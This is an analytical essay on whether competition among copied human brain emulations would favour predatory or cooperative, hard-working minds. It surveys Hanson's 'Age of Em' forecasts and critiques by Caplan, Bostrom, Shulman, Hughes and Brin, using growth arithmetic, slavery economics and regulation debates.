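# Whether competition among copying minds favors predatory ruthlessness or cooperative industriousness

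## What copying minds are and what it would mean for ruthlessness to win

An emulation, also called an upload or an em, is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, technicians would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, model each small part on a computer, and run the whole model with a physical or virtual body. The result would be a person in software, whom anyone with spare hardware could copy. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have argued about which sort of person would become most common in a population that grows by copying. Some expect the winners to be those who seize resources or give up everything humane, while others expect them to be hard-working, trustworthy people living under law.

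In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares emulating a brain to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can port it without understanding the program itself. Hanson supposes that engineers could similarly model synapses and cells well enough to run a brain while knowing very little about how the brain as a whole produces thought. If he is right, people could copy minds long before they could redesign them, and the first emulations would have ordinary human motives. Whether they would also be conscious is a separate dispute, because selection depends on how they behave.

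*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that matches the outputs by other means is only a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can write in her style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

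Nobody has emulated a human being or is close to doing so. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have not recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, in any species, even a worm with a few hundred neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104. A hopeful recent estimate, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, is that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within a few years.

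### Reproduction by copying

A human child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity, then needs training, and may grow up to reject most of what its parents care about. A copied emulation starts as an adult with the original's memories, skills and habits up to the moment of copying, and it can begin work at once. Hanson argues that the remaining limits on reproduction are economic and political, namely who will pay for copies and who will try to stop them. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that such a population could double in days or less. The total population can't grow faster than the supply of computers for long, but one group can still grow quickly on a fixed stock of hardware if it takes over machines that others used to rent.

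All the copies descended from one original human form a copy clan. A variant is a clan, or a branch of one, that differs from others in values or habits and passes the difference on when copied.

Inheritance is nearly perfect at the moment of copying. Bostrom notes that a technician can check the new file against the old one before running it, so random mutation almost disappears. But copies then learn, age and pick up new ideas, any of which can shift their values. Hanson suspects that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different in some way. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a drastic remedy in which people save an emulation whose loyalties they have tested, run copies of it only briefly, and replace each one with a fresh copy of the same saved state before its values can drift. The fidelity of inheritance would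 therefore depend partly on how long people let copies live.

Exact copying also changes where new variants come from. If mutation is rare, selection would act mostly on differences that already exist among the people who are scanned, plus whatever drift adds later. There would still be plenty of variety. Bostrom, for example, thinks it safe to assume that some people alive now would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and gladly give up leisure to make more.

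### Measuring who wins

Selection is the change in a population that results when some variants gain copies or resources faster than others. The number of emulations is a poor measure of that change. According to Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, the hardware needed to run an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so one mind running at a thousand times human speed takes about as much hardware as a thousand minds at human speed. He also expects most emulations to be "spurs", short-lived copies made for one task and then ended or retired, so a clan might run a million of them one day and none the next. Shares of hardware and wealth are better measures because they are steadier and determine who can afford to make more copies.

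Bostrom distinguishes two ways a variant can lose. Its members may run out of resources and die out. Or they may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but hold a shrinking share of population and wealth because everyone else grows faster, even if no one takes anything from them.

The arithmetic of growth is simple, and much of the worry about copying minds comes from it. Suppose that a variant starts with 0.1% of the population and the hardware, and that its holdings grow 5% faster per copying round than everyone else's. The source of the 5% makes no difference. It could be theft, longer hours or better bookkeeping. The ratio of the variant's holdings to the rest begins at 1 to 999, and every round multiplies it by 1.05:

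ratio after n rounds = (1/999) × 1.05^n

The variant makes up half the population when 1.05^n reaches 999, which takes ln 999 / ln 1.05, or about 142, rounds. After roughly 142 more rounds, it makes up 99.9%. Reaching half takes under three years at one copying round a week, or about 4,000 years at human generations of 28 years.

Starting out rare does little to hold back a variant that has an advantage. With a 5% advantage, a variant that starts at one in a million needs about 283 rounds to draw level, only twice as long as one that starts at 0.1%, which is a thousand times more common. The size of the advantage matters more. With a 1% advantage, the variant that starts at 0.1% needs about 694 rounds, or 13 years of weekly copying.

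This result depends heavily on two assumptions, that copies keep the trait and that its advantage lasts. If 5% of the variant's copies lose the trait each round, through second thoughts or an employer's correction, the variant's relative growth factor falls to 1.05 × 0.95, which is slightly below one, and the takeover never happens. The advantage almost certainly wouldn't last through 4,000 years of human history, because laws, religions and technologies would change many times. Even in three years, the surroundings of emulations might change a lot. For his forecasts Hanson assumes an economy that doubles every month, so 142 weeks would contain more than thirty doublings, and a trait that helps at the start might be useless by the tenth.

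Because emulations run so fast, a risk that is small per generation can also be large per calendar year. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a hostile review of Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating biological humans, or taking their property without consent or payment. Because emulations would live through millennia in one calendar year, he puts the chance per human year at around 40%. That figure assumes about a hundred generations in the year, each with the same independent chance of expropriation. But a legal order that has survived ninety-nine generations may well be less likely to fail in the next.

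### What "ruthless" and "cooperative" cover

"Ruthless" can describe three traits that needn't go together.

Predation is gaining resources by force, theft or fraud instead of by production and trade. Among emulations it would include stealing people. Hanson warns that thieves who stole even one copy of a person could duplicate it by the million and torture the duplicates into working. Predation would also include influencing governments to pass unfair legislation, which Bostrom counts as a subtle form of robbery, alongside coups and small assaults.

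Wanting as many copies of oneself as possible is a different trait, and it isn't obviously a winning one. On Hanson's account, people who copy themselves indiscriminately because they like the company become numerous in the short term, but then lose out in wealth and eventually in population, because too many of their copies don't earn enough to support themselves. People who are reluctant to copy themselves also lose out. The advantage goes to those who make copies when doing so is a good investment, which doesn't require a strong desire to multiply.

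Indifference to one's own rest or survival is the trait that figures most in the forecasts. An emulation who has it works nearly all the time and accepts that a copy of her will end when its task does. Hanson describes a person who regards losing a copy as not much worse than drinking too much at a party and forgetting it. Such people could be very productive. Shulman estimates that saving a worker at her sharpest, running a copy for one short job and then deleting it might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour. The hardship, which an observer might find chilling, falls on the worker herself, who may be scrupulously honest with everyone else. A thief, meanwhile, may care a great deal about his own rest and survival. So if we found that competition favors tireless workers who accept death, we could not conclude from that alone whether it favors thieves.

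"Cooperative" is ambiguous too. It may mean loyalty to one's own copies, fair dealing with other clans, or obedience to law, and a clan can have any of these without the others. For example, a clan might keep its bargains where there are no courts, or obey every law while lobbying for a new one that would give it a rival's property.

A parochial strategy means cooperating with one's own copies while exploiting everyone else. It is the easiest strategy to mistake for general good character, because the copies treat each other so well. Imagine ten thousand copies of one accountant who pool their savings, cover one another's debts and never lie to each other. Other clans hire them to keep the books, and each copy skims a little from each client into the common fund. When a client grows suspicious and hires an auditor, the auditor may be another copy of the same accountant, who reports that everything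 is in order. The copies' loyalty to each other is what lets them get away with stealing from their clients. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even identical twins. He therefore expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism, one that can undermine trust in professional experts.

Shulman also describes a more violent case, in which either of two powers could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own survival wouldn't attack. But the loss would be routine for a group whose members accept deletion every day in the group's service, since new hardware could soon run replacements. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that emulations with strongly shared values might be less tempted to steal from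 their own copies, but says they would still need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by other people's copies.

Loyalty can also benefit outsiders, depending on the rules they apply. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse credit to any upload whose clan-mate has deliberately defaulted. A copy who cheated a bank would then hurt thousands of people she cares about, so the more she cares about them, the better protected the bank is. The rule would do little against the accountants described above until someone caught one of them.

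### Who chooses the copies

Much also depends on who decides which minds get copied. If emulations decide for themselves, the variants that spread are those that agree to be copied. Hanson supposes that many would agree whenever they expected the copy to find its life worth living at the going wage. He argues that a few willing people in each trade would be enough to pull wages down toward subsistence.

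Investors who fund new hardware want their money back, so Hanson expects them to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Employers might select even more strongly for compliance. Caplan asks in Econlib why anyone would copy a difficult person when humble workaholics are available, and concludes that emulations would be "heavily selected for docility" and pose no serious threat to mankind. This seems inconsistent with his figure of 40% a year, but he presents that figure as a consequence of Hanson's view that emulations would behave much like the rest of us.

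The state could also forbid, tax or license copying. As Bostrom points out, how a society is set up partly determines which types are fit. For example, confiscating the hardware of any clan that steals would turn theft from an advantage into a handicap, provided that the police can catch the thieves.

When lenders, employers or officials choose which minds are copied, selection resembles breeding. Farmers made cattle tame by deciding which animals would have calves, so a bull could not father the herd just by winning fights. Boudry and Friederich make this argument about artificial intelligence in *The Selfish Machine?*, in answer to Dan Hendrycks, who holds that natural selection will give AI systems drives for dominance and self-preservation. They argue that where foresighted agents direct the process, domestication is the better model, and even a harsh market need not produce selfishness.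 The argument applies to emulations as long as somebody else controls the copying. In a struggle, by contrast, a variant spreads by any means that gets it hardware, including seizing it.

Breeding doesn't guarantee gentleness toward everybody, though. People have bred dogs to fight. A docile emulation is docile toward her employer, and a fraudulent employer will want docile fraudsters. Lenders want to be repaid and may not ask where the money came from. Those who choose which emulations to copy also compete with each other, so if firms that copy predators grow faster than firms that don't, competition between firms will favor predators. And the choosers may not stay in charge. Once emulations own wealth, they can finance their own copies, and a clan that seizes hardware can use it without anyone's approval.

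How far breeding would hold and where struggle would take over is a factual question, but no one can observe the answer because no emulations exist. The available evidence comes from forecasts, models and things that partly resemble emulations. Reasoned forecasts address emulations directly but rest on assumptions about prices, laws and technology that nobody can yet check. Game theory and economic models of theft and property can show which strategies would spread, but only under conditions the modeler chooses. In computer experiments real programs compete, and some copy themselves exactly, but they aren't human minds. Natural clones and identical twins share genes but not memories or a lifetime of habits. Human families, clans and powerful groups have human motives and have fought over real property, under all sorts of laws and under none, but they could not produce a trained adult in a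 week.

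## The forecast of content, hard-working, law-abiding emulations

Robin Hanson has made the most detailed forecast of an economy of copied minds, and it is fairly cheerful. He argued the core of it in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and described the resulting society in *The Age of Em* (2016; longer edition 2018). In both he assumes that emulations are cheap, workers and firms compete, and governments regulate lightly. He concludes that most emulations would be talented, sociable people who work most of the day for little more than their running costs and are glad to be alive.

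### How wages would fall

In 1994 Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, so the copy will have to live on what she can earn by drafting contracts. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would find that life worth living. She may agree even if the copy starts out in debt for the hardware she runs on, as long as the copy's wage covers the repayments and a tolerable life.

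The offer still makes sense after a thousand copies. Each new lawyer lowers the price of legal work slightly, and copying continues until the wage falls to the lowest income at which she would make another copy. Lawyers who insist on more lose their clients. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are her copies. She can also enter other trades by borrowing to train a copy wherever the wage would cover the cost of training.

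Wages could stop falling because capable emulations refuse to make copies who would live so poorly, or because pay reaches the subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware and energy an emulation runs on. Hanson doesn't expect refusal to stop the fall, because emulations who are willing to make such copies will come to outnumber those who refuse.

By 2016 Hanson had put rough numbers on this. He expects that once technicians have scanned a thousand people who can compete for jobs, and found a thousand useful small adjustments to an emulated brain, almost all wages will lie within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether he meant wages 50% above subsistence or 1%, and a commenter there, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10% would be typical.

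Poorly paid emulations could still be highly skilled. In passages that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that copying would make the best lawyer as plentiful as a mediocre one, so most of the extra pay for talent would disappear and employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Hanson makes two large assumptions in these passages: that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves, and that they haven't organized to avoid competing with each other. A cartel of the best clans could keep wages up for as long as it held together.

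### Why good investors would win

Once wages are low, a lineage grows by investing well. Hanson expects that over many rounds of copying, selection will favor values that bring the highest long-term return on everything a lineage can buy, including copies, training and rest. Lenders would speed this up by lending to the people most likely to repay.

An invented example shows why lineages lose by making too few copies or too many. Three lineages start with 100 units of wealth each, and a copy costs 5. Each lineage has ten good openings, where a copy returns 20% of its cost per round. After those are filled, only bad openings remain, where a copy loses 10%. Money not spent on copies is lent to others and earns 5%. Each lineage's openings grow in proportion to its wealth.

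| Lineage | Copies at the start | Growth per round | Wealth after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-shy | 2 | 6.5% | 352 |
| Investor | 10 | 12.5% | 1,055 |
| Copy-mad | 20 | 5% | 265 |

The copy-shy lineage lends money at 5% when its own copies could have earned 20% on it. The copy-mad lineage wastes money on copies who can't cover their own costs. At first it has twice as many members as the investor lineage, but the investor lineage overtakes it in numbers too in the eleventh round.

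By this arithmetic, an investor should take an opening that returns 30% even if it means cheating a customer. Hanson's winners are law-abiding only if courts, customers or other clans make crime a poor investment, so that part of the forecast needs a separate argument.

Hanson suggests in a footnote that selection would favor people who value returns over short, independent periods roughly by their logarithm. This is because wealth multiplies from round to round, so one total loss wipes out every earlier gain. A gamble with a 60% chance of tripling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it gains 80% on average, yet a lineage that stakes everything on it ten times in a row has about a 0.6% chance of having anything left. If a hundred copies each try a separate gamble with a small stake, the failures hardly matter. Selection should therefore favor people who will boldly risk a single copy but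 are careful with the clan's whole estate.

To support the broader claim that competition shapes tastes, Hanson cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. He takes from it the idea that inherited values should evolve, given enough generations, to support the largest population that current technology can sustain, and the fastest sustainable growth as technology improves. In a simplified case, each lineage has a break-even income, above which it grows and below which it shrinks, and population growth pushes incomes down. Incomes keep falling until only the lineage with the lowest break-even income can maintain its numbers. Spending on anything that doesn't help a lineage grow raises its break-even income, so lineages with expensive tastes die out.

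Hanson thinks this process has been too slow to keep up with recent human history, and that this explains why populations are shrinking in rich countries. With copying, generations could pass faster than the economy changes. He doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible, though, because rest or comfort would survive if it improved their work enough to make up for the time and resources it used.

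### The people Hanson expects

Hanson bases his forecast of the winners' personalities on people who do well at work now. He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. He predicts that they would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and calm, as well as married, religious and early to rise, because those traits are associated with productivity. Most would have lived at least 50 subjective years, since he thinks productivity peaks late. He expects them to lie less and commit fewer crimes, partly because of their age.

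This is the best-supported part of the forecast. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he drew on many dozens of articles about what correlates with productivity. But a weak correlation between a trait and productivity allows many exceptions, even in a very select group. Suppose that conscientiousness correlates with productivity at 0.2, that both follow bell curves, and that the pattern holds at the extremes. The thousand most productive of eight billion people would then be about one standard deviation more conscientious than average, a level that roughly one person in six reaches. About 140 of the thousand would be less conscientious than the average person. If agreeableness correlates at only 0.1, about 300 would be less agreeable than average. Hiring for output would make pleasant people more common, but many unpleasant clans would still be selected, and section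 one's arithmetic shows how little a rare variant needs to spread.

The forecast of a long working day rests more on economics. An emulation still uses hardware during leisure, and on near-subsistence pay she can't afford much leisure. Hanson suggests perhaps 12 hours of work per subjective day. The figure would depend on how quickly tired emulations start making mistakes.

He has weaker grounds for expecting emulations to be comfortable with short-lived copies. He estimates that using such copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but lose whatever they might have learned for later use. Emulations who don't mind ending would therefore undercut those who regard it as death. The saving is plausible, but data on productive people can't show how they would react to ending, because nobody has ever faced the choice. A person who feels calm about deletion beforehand may change her mind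 when it is about to happen.

Clans would also make promises more credible. Hanson expects a clan to act as one party in finance, lawsuits, politics and wage bargaining. Courts could hold all copies liable for what any one of them does, and in 1994 Hanson suggested that clans could insure themselves against the resulting fines. One copy's theft would then put the whole clan's wealth at risk, which a careful clan would avoid. Clans could also buy shares in the firms that employ them, so that they would lose money if their members slacked. Game theorists have modeled how the honesty that a shared reputation can support depends on how often outsiders catch cheats.

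An emulation's loyalty to her team would compete with her loyalty to her clan. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and in the chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) he predicts that emulations would identify less with their personalities and more with a particular team. If a team includes members of different clans, a copy who cheats outsiders to benefit her clan may be cheating her closest friends. This would count against the parochial strategy, though a clan could still exploit people outside both the clan and its members' teams.

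All of this depends on law that works, which Hanson has some reasons to expect. Archived copies could help a court establish what a defendant knew and intended, and a short-lived police officer could read private records, report any crime she found and then end, so that nothing else she read got out. But he also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many firms and cities, and those coalitions might control the police. In 1994 he argued that revolts are rare because potential rebels struggle to coordinate and fear being the next victims. If short people killed all the tall people tonight, for example, blond people might be next. This argument is less reassuring about copy clans, because they could coordinate far more easily than groups like these can.

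### Whether the workers would be happy

Hanson thinks emulations could live comfortably on near-subsistence pay. They need not feel hunger, pain or sickness, and could spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. He adds that "productive people are happier". This correlation is weak evidence that happiness makes people more productive, since success at work may instead make them happier. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

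In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), the economists Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi paid students for each correct answer when adding two-digit numbers against the clock. They ran three kinds of experiment, with more than 700 participants in all. Some participants, chosen at random, first watched a comedy clip or received chocolate, fruit and drinks. They were about 12% more productive, attempting more sums without becoming less accurate. Students who had recently suffered a bereavement or a serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive than others.

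For *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2023), Clement Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward surveyed the mood of about 1,800 sales workers in 11 British Telecom call centers every week for six months. Good sales can cheer people up, so the researchers used changes in local weather to isolate the effect of mood on sales. Customers phoned from all over the country, so the weather outside a call center had little to do with how willing they were to buy. Happier workers made more calls per hour, kept closer to their schedules and turned more calls into sales. Oxford University put the productivity gain at 13% when it announced the first results in 2019.

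Either gain would be enormous if it lasted, since even a 5% advantage becomes large as it compounds. But a comedy clip lifts someone's mood for minutes, and even the call-center study followed people for only six months. Both studies compared moods among ordinary workers, whereas copying would select people with a particular temperament and keep them at work for subjective decades. Neither study compared happy workers with frightened ones, which is the comparison that matters if an owner can use threats.

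Research on overwork bears more directly on people who work 12 hours a day. *All Work and No Play?* (2016), a meta-analysis by Malissa Clark and colleagues, found that workaholism, a compulsion to work, was associated with burnout, job stress and poorer mental and physical health, but was generally unrelated to conscientiousness. Engagement is energetic absorption in one's work rather than compulsion. *Work Engagement* (2011), a meta-analysis by Michael Christian, Adela Garza and Jerel Slaughter, found that it had a correlation of about 0.4 with performance of job tasks. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Advice for the Workaholic in Your Life*, a popular summary of the research, workaholics are no more productive than others, and compulsion effectively cancels the benefits of engagement.

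If these findings carried over to emulations, employers would do best to copy people who love their work, and Hanson's prediction of contentment would look sound. Short-lived copies weaken this inference somewhat, because burnout takes months or years to develop, and a copy made from a rested original in the morning and ended that night will never reach it. An employer could make a new copy of a compulsive worker each day and get her long hours without her ever burning out.

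Only some parts of happiness may make workers more profitable. Nobody hears how a student sounds while adding numbers, so the extra sums must come from something in the mood itself, perhaps alertness or willingness to try. A salesperson's customers do hear a warm voice, and an emulation who could fake it perfectly might sell as much as one who felt it. Faking warmth tires humans, which would favor real warmth as long as emulated brains work like ours. But if technicians learned to adjust the parts of a mood separately, they could keep the alertness and the warm voice and remove the pleasure. Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* arguing that capital-owners would choose whatever mood made workers most productive. Bostrom worries about a future of efficient work without joy.

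In *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that plantation slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain, though they were worse off. This is an awkward example for the forecast that productive emulations will be content. In his 1994 argument, the lawyer whose copies take over the market is the one who thinks a hard life is worth living. That is slightly different from being happy, since a gloomy stoic might think the same.

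### Slaves bred for docility

Caplan agrees that competition would select hard workers, but thinks most of them would be slaves. In his reply to Hanson on Econlib, he claims that most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would choose the first brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies wake up. He thinks that, apart from morals and law, employers' only reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. Copying would remove that uncertainty, because an employer could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and threaten every later copy with pain for doing less.

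The threats might seldom be necessary. Slaveholders sent defiant slaves to "breakers", as Caplan notes in another Econlib post (2016), but someone who picks a docile mind to copy avoids that expense.

Caplan was answering *The Future of Slavery*, in which Hanson had reviewed research on how slavery worked. Full control enforced by pain suited rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. In complex jobs, where motivation and judgment matter more, owners more often let slaves decide details and keep some earnings. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs, for which full control would be inefficient, and lenders could get what they wanted through debt. He found no data on docility in historical slave prices, but in personality research docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain,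 so successful people would be unlikely to volunteer if they expected slavery.

The economic historian Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, judged some of Hanson's historical claims wrong and others contestable, and first addressed the claim that slaves were usually a minority. Hanson puts slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, but the 1860 census counted nearly four million in the slave states, about a third of the people there. This doesn't undermine the argument about complex jobs, but it makes the rarity of slavery weaker evidence against Caplan.

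Peter McCluskey points out in a comment under Caplan's post that speed makes supervision harder. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a daily visit from a human owner comes about once every three years. The owner would need emulated overseers, who would themselves need overseeing. Caplan cites Stalin's nuclear scientists as proof that terror can motivate complex work. But according to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Caplan has also conceded that Soviet and Nazi slaves normally had low productivity.

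Hanson's other argument, that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, depends heavily on how low wages are. If an emulation's hardware costs 100 and a free worker produces and is paid 110, an owner who enslaves her can gain at most 10. If he loses a tenth of her output to resentment or supervision, he is left with 99 and loses money. If free output and pay are instead 400, the top of Hanson's factor of four, the same loss leaves 360, and the owner keeps 260 after paying for the hardware. Owners could then copy their slaves until competition pushed the price of work down and the profit disappeared. At that point, either slavery or free labor could win, depending on which got more work from the same hardware.

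Trained specialists would be more tempting to enslave. In 1994 Hanson expected sellers of skilled labor to charge well above running costs to recover what they had spent on training. Someone who steals a trained mind can collect that margin without paying for the training, which helps explain why Hanson thinks emulations would be so afraid of theft.

Low profits are a better argument against Caplan's scenario of terrorized slaves than against his scenario of docile ones, because owning a worker who does her best without threats requires no extra spending on guards. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom raises the similar possibility that selection might produce minds who live much like slaves and enjoy it. Such a worker could differ from Hanson's contented employee only in owning nothing and having no say in who gets copied.

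### Hughes, Brin and the limits of law

James Hughes, a bioethicist, objected to Hanson's scenario from the left. He had called it a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. The two argued by email in 2006 and published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes didn't dispute that an unregulated market would select diligent workers who accept subsistence pay, but he thought a democracy could change what the market selects for. He proposed a working week of at most 50 hours, a ban on drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that every upload spend at least 30% of its processing on unpaid pursuits of its own. He also supported limits on copying and a guaranteed basic income.

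Hanson replied that he had modeled light regulation because economists usually begin there, and that he wasn't against regulation as such. But he argued that wages can stay far above hardware costs only if the law prevents most potential emulations from existing, and he considers it good to create lives worth living. Hughes answered that people who don't exist have no rights. Hughes also wanted to move wealth from rich to poor. Hanson asked who the poor were, since a clan of a million poor copies might together be very rich.

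Hanson's best argument is that a minimum wage for emulations would be hard to enforce. Suppose that an emulation costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year, but he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies wouldn't report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer in every country that could run an emulation efficiently. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes said that the answer to evasion is better enforcement, which technology should make cheaper, but he agreed that enforcement would have to be global.

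John Smith is also a problem for Hanson's forecast. He is hard-working, trusts his clan and invests for profit, much like the people Hanson expects to win. He breaks the law because those qualities make it easy and lucrative. If inspectors seldom find hidden computers, his lineage will outgrow its law-abiding competitors. His crime does less direct harm than theft, but copies who keep quiet about an illegal payroll could also keep quiet about fraud.

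The novelist David Brin, whose comments appear with the debate, expected predation. He compared Hanson's world to the early seas, where simple organisms multiplied until they ran short of resources and others evolved to eat them. He thought emulations would start preying on one another even if the humans who owned the computers forbade it, because any emulation that found a way to live off others would multiply explosively. This assumes that the victims can't adapt in time and that the owners can't switch the predators off. Brin did think the owners could change the conditions, perhaps by taxing rapid copying or by making the environment so complicated that a few carefully raised offspring did better than a horde of copies.

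## Forecasts in which selection drives out humane values

David Brin imagined predators that would have to attack others. Bostrom describes two futures in which most of what people value disappears without any attack. He doesn't predict either one. He disputes the comfortable belief that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so until now. He thinks we have no strong reason to expect competition to favor lives worth living, or to expect the opposite.

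### Outsourced minds and endless work

In the first future, neuroscientists learn to separate emulated brains into modules, such as those for language or arithmetic, and to connect modules from different people. An emulation who does her own accounts finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads her goals and runs her life for her. Emulations who prefer to do such things themselves, whom Bostrom compares to people who knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and lose ground. The economy might end up rich and technically advanced but consist only of modules and colonies of modules, with no conscious beings.

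Bostrom grants that mental modules might need to be tailored to each other so closely that the most efficient combination is roughly a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to expect this, since the human design may be best only for minds made of nerve cells. His scenario also requires much more knowledge than copying a brain does. If Hanson is right that engineers could run a brain without understanding it, the first emulations would be whole people, and nobody could sell separate modules until neuroscience had advanced much further.

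In the second future, emulations stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy humor, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake, and Bostrom points out that this taste helped our ancestors reproduce but may not help emulations. The fittest emulations might spend all their time on drab, repetitive tasks that improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Hanson forecasts the same pressure but a milder result, because he expects rest and contentment to make workers more productive overall. Bostrom offers no evidence that joyless workers would produce more. The experiments in which cheerful students added more sums are mild evidence against that claim, though only for brains like ours.

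Play and art might survive as ways to advertise ability, though Bostrom has several doubts about this. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and a witty poem may show a poet's fitness in the same way. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which emulations wouldn't need because they reproduce by copying. An auditor might also inspect a mind and certify its abilities directly, much as lenders now check bank statements instead of judging borrowers by their watches. And some displays aren't worth preserving, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, in which rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth.

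Neither future depends on theft, so catching every thief would not prevent either one. The woman who rents an arithmetic module pays for it, and the drudge may never have broken a promise. Of the traits that "ruthless" can describe, these futures involve only indifference to one's own rest and survival.

The losers might not become poorer. Suppose everybody's wealth grows 5% per copying round, and one lineage then spends 1% of its wealth each round on music and holidays. Relative to a lineage that spends nothing, its wealth halves about every 69 rounds, or sixteen months at one round a week, but in absolute terms it grows about fourteenfold over that time. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the thriftier lineage is using up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He concedes that strict property rights might limit the loss to things the spending lineage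 never owned. He also allows that humane people could end up with more in total if efficient but unfeeling competitors added enough to the world's wealth.

### The argument for a single power

Bostrom considers two ways to prevent these outcomes. One is to stop joyless or mindless variants from appearing, but he thinks some people alive today would happily become such variants. The other is to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize whole, conscious minds so that humane people remained competitive.

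A tax may not be needed, because people who value humane lives could spend their own money on them. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

Bostrom first doubts that anyone could enforce property rights perfectly. If the efficient types become immensely powerful, they may rob the others or buy the laws they want. Humane people could rob them back, but he expects the more productive side to gain on balance. That is uncertain, since in some economists' models of conflict the poorer side has more reason to fight.

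Values may also drift. Whenever a humane person turns into a joyless worker, or makes copies who do, someone else must change the other way to keep the balance. A net loss of 1% per round would reduce the humane lineage's share exactly as much as the holidays do in the example above.

Finally, the survival of humane minds may be a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute to it. A million people might all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her own contribution will hardly matter, so nobody contributes. This argument is strong for people who care what strangers will be like in a million years, but weaker for someone who likes music, because she gets to hear the concerts she pays for.

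Bostrom argues that one country can't solve the problem by taxing its most efficient producers, because selection would then operate between countries. If economies doubled every month, as Hanson assumes, a country growing a tenth more slowly than its rival would have an economy about a twelfth the size of its rival's after three years. Its leaders might foresee this and abandon the tax at once. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could steer selection for long. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, able to enforce rules on everyone. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce. He admits that creating one might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

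The weak step in this argument is the inference that people who grow slowly will lose everything. A small country can keep its holidays for as long as its large neighbors can't profitably invade it, buy it out or subvert its government. Bostrom himself describes a way in which less efficient people could survive even a general war over resources. Alliances in that war would probably shift and include both efficient and less efficient people. If mind-scanning allowed people to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, coalitions would bid for unaffiliated people, and some humane people would strike good bargains with the eventual winners, who couldn't abandon them afterwards.

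Bostrom considers this a wasteful and risky detour, and he thinks the victorious alliance would amount to a singleton anyway. But he concedes a lot by allowing for it. Emulations, unlike plants competing for light, can bargain with each other, so greater efficiency alone doesn't determine who survives.

### Groups whose members accept deletion

Shulman argues that an unregulated market would favor superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group can make full use of short-lived copies of its best workers, but Shulman expects experiments in training to give it an even larger advantage. The group could teach a million copies of one person by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest to free the hardware. It could also alter the emulation software to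 mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would probably leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

People who cared about their own survival would object to being the failed experiments. Some improvements might also work only on the brain in which the group discovered them. Rivals couldn't use those, so a clan with many willing subjects would keep extending its lead.

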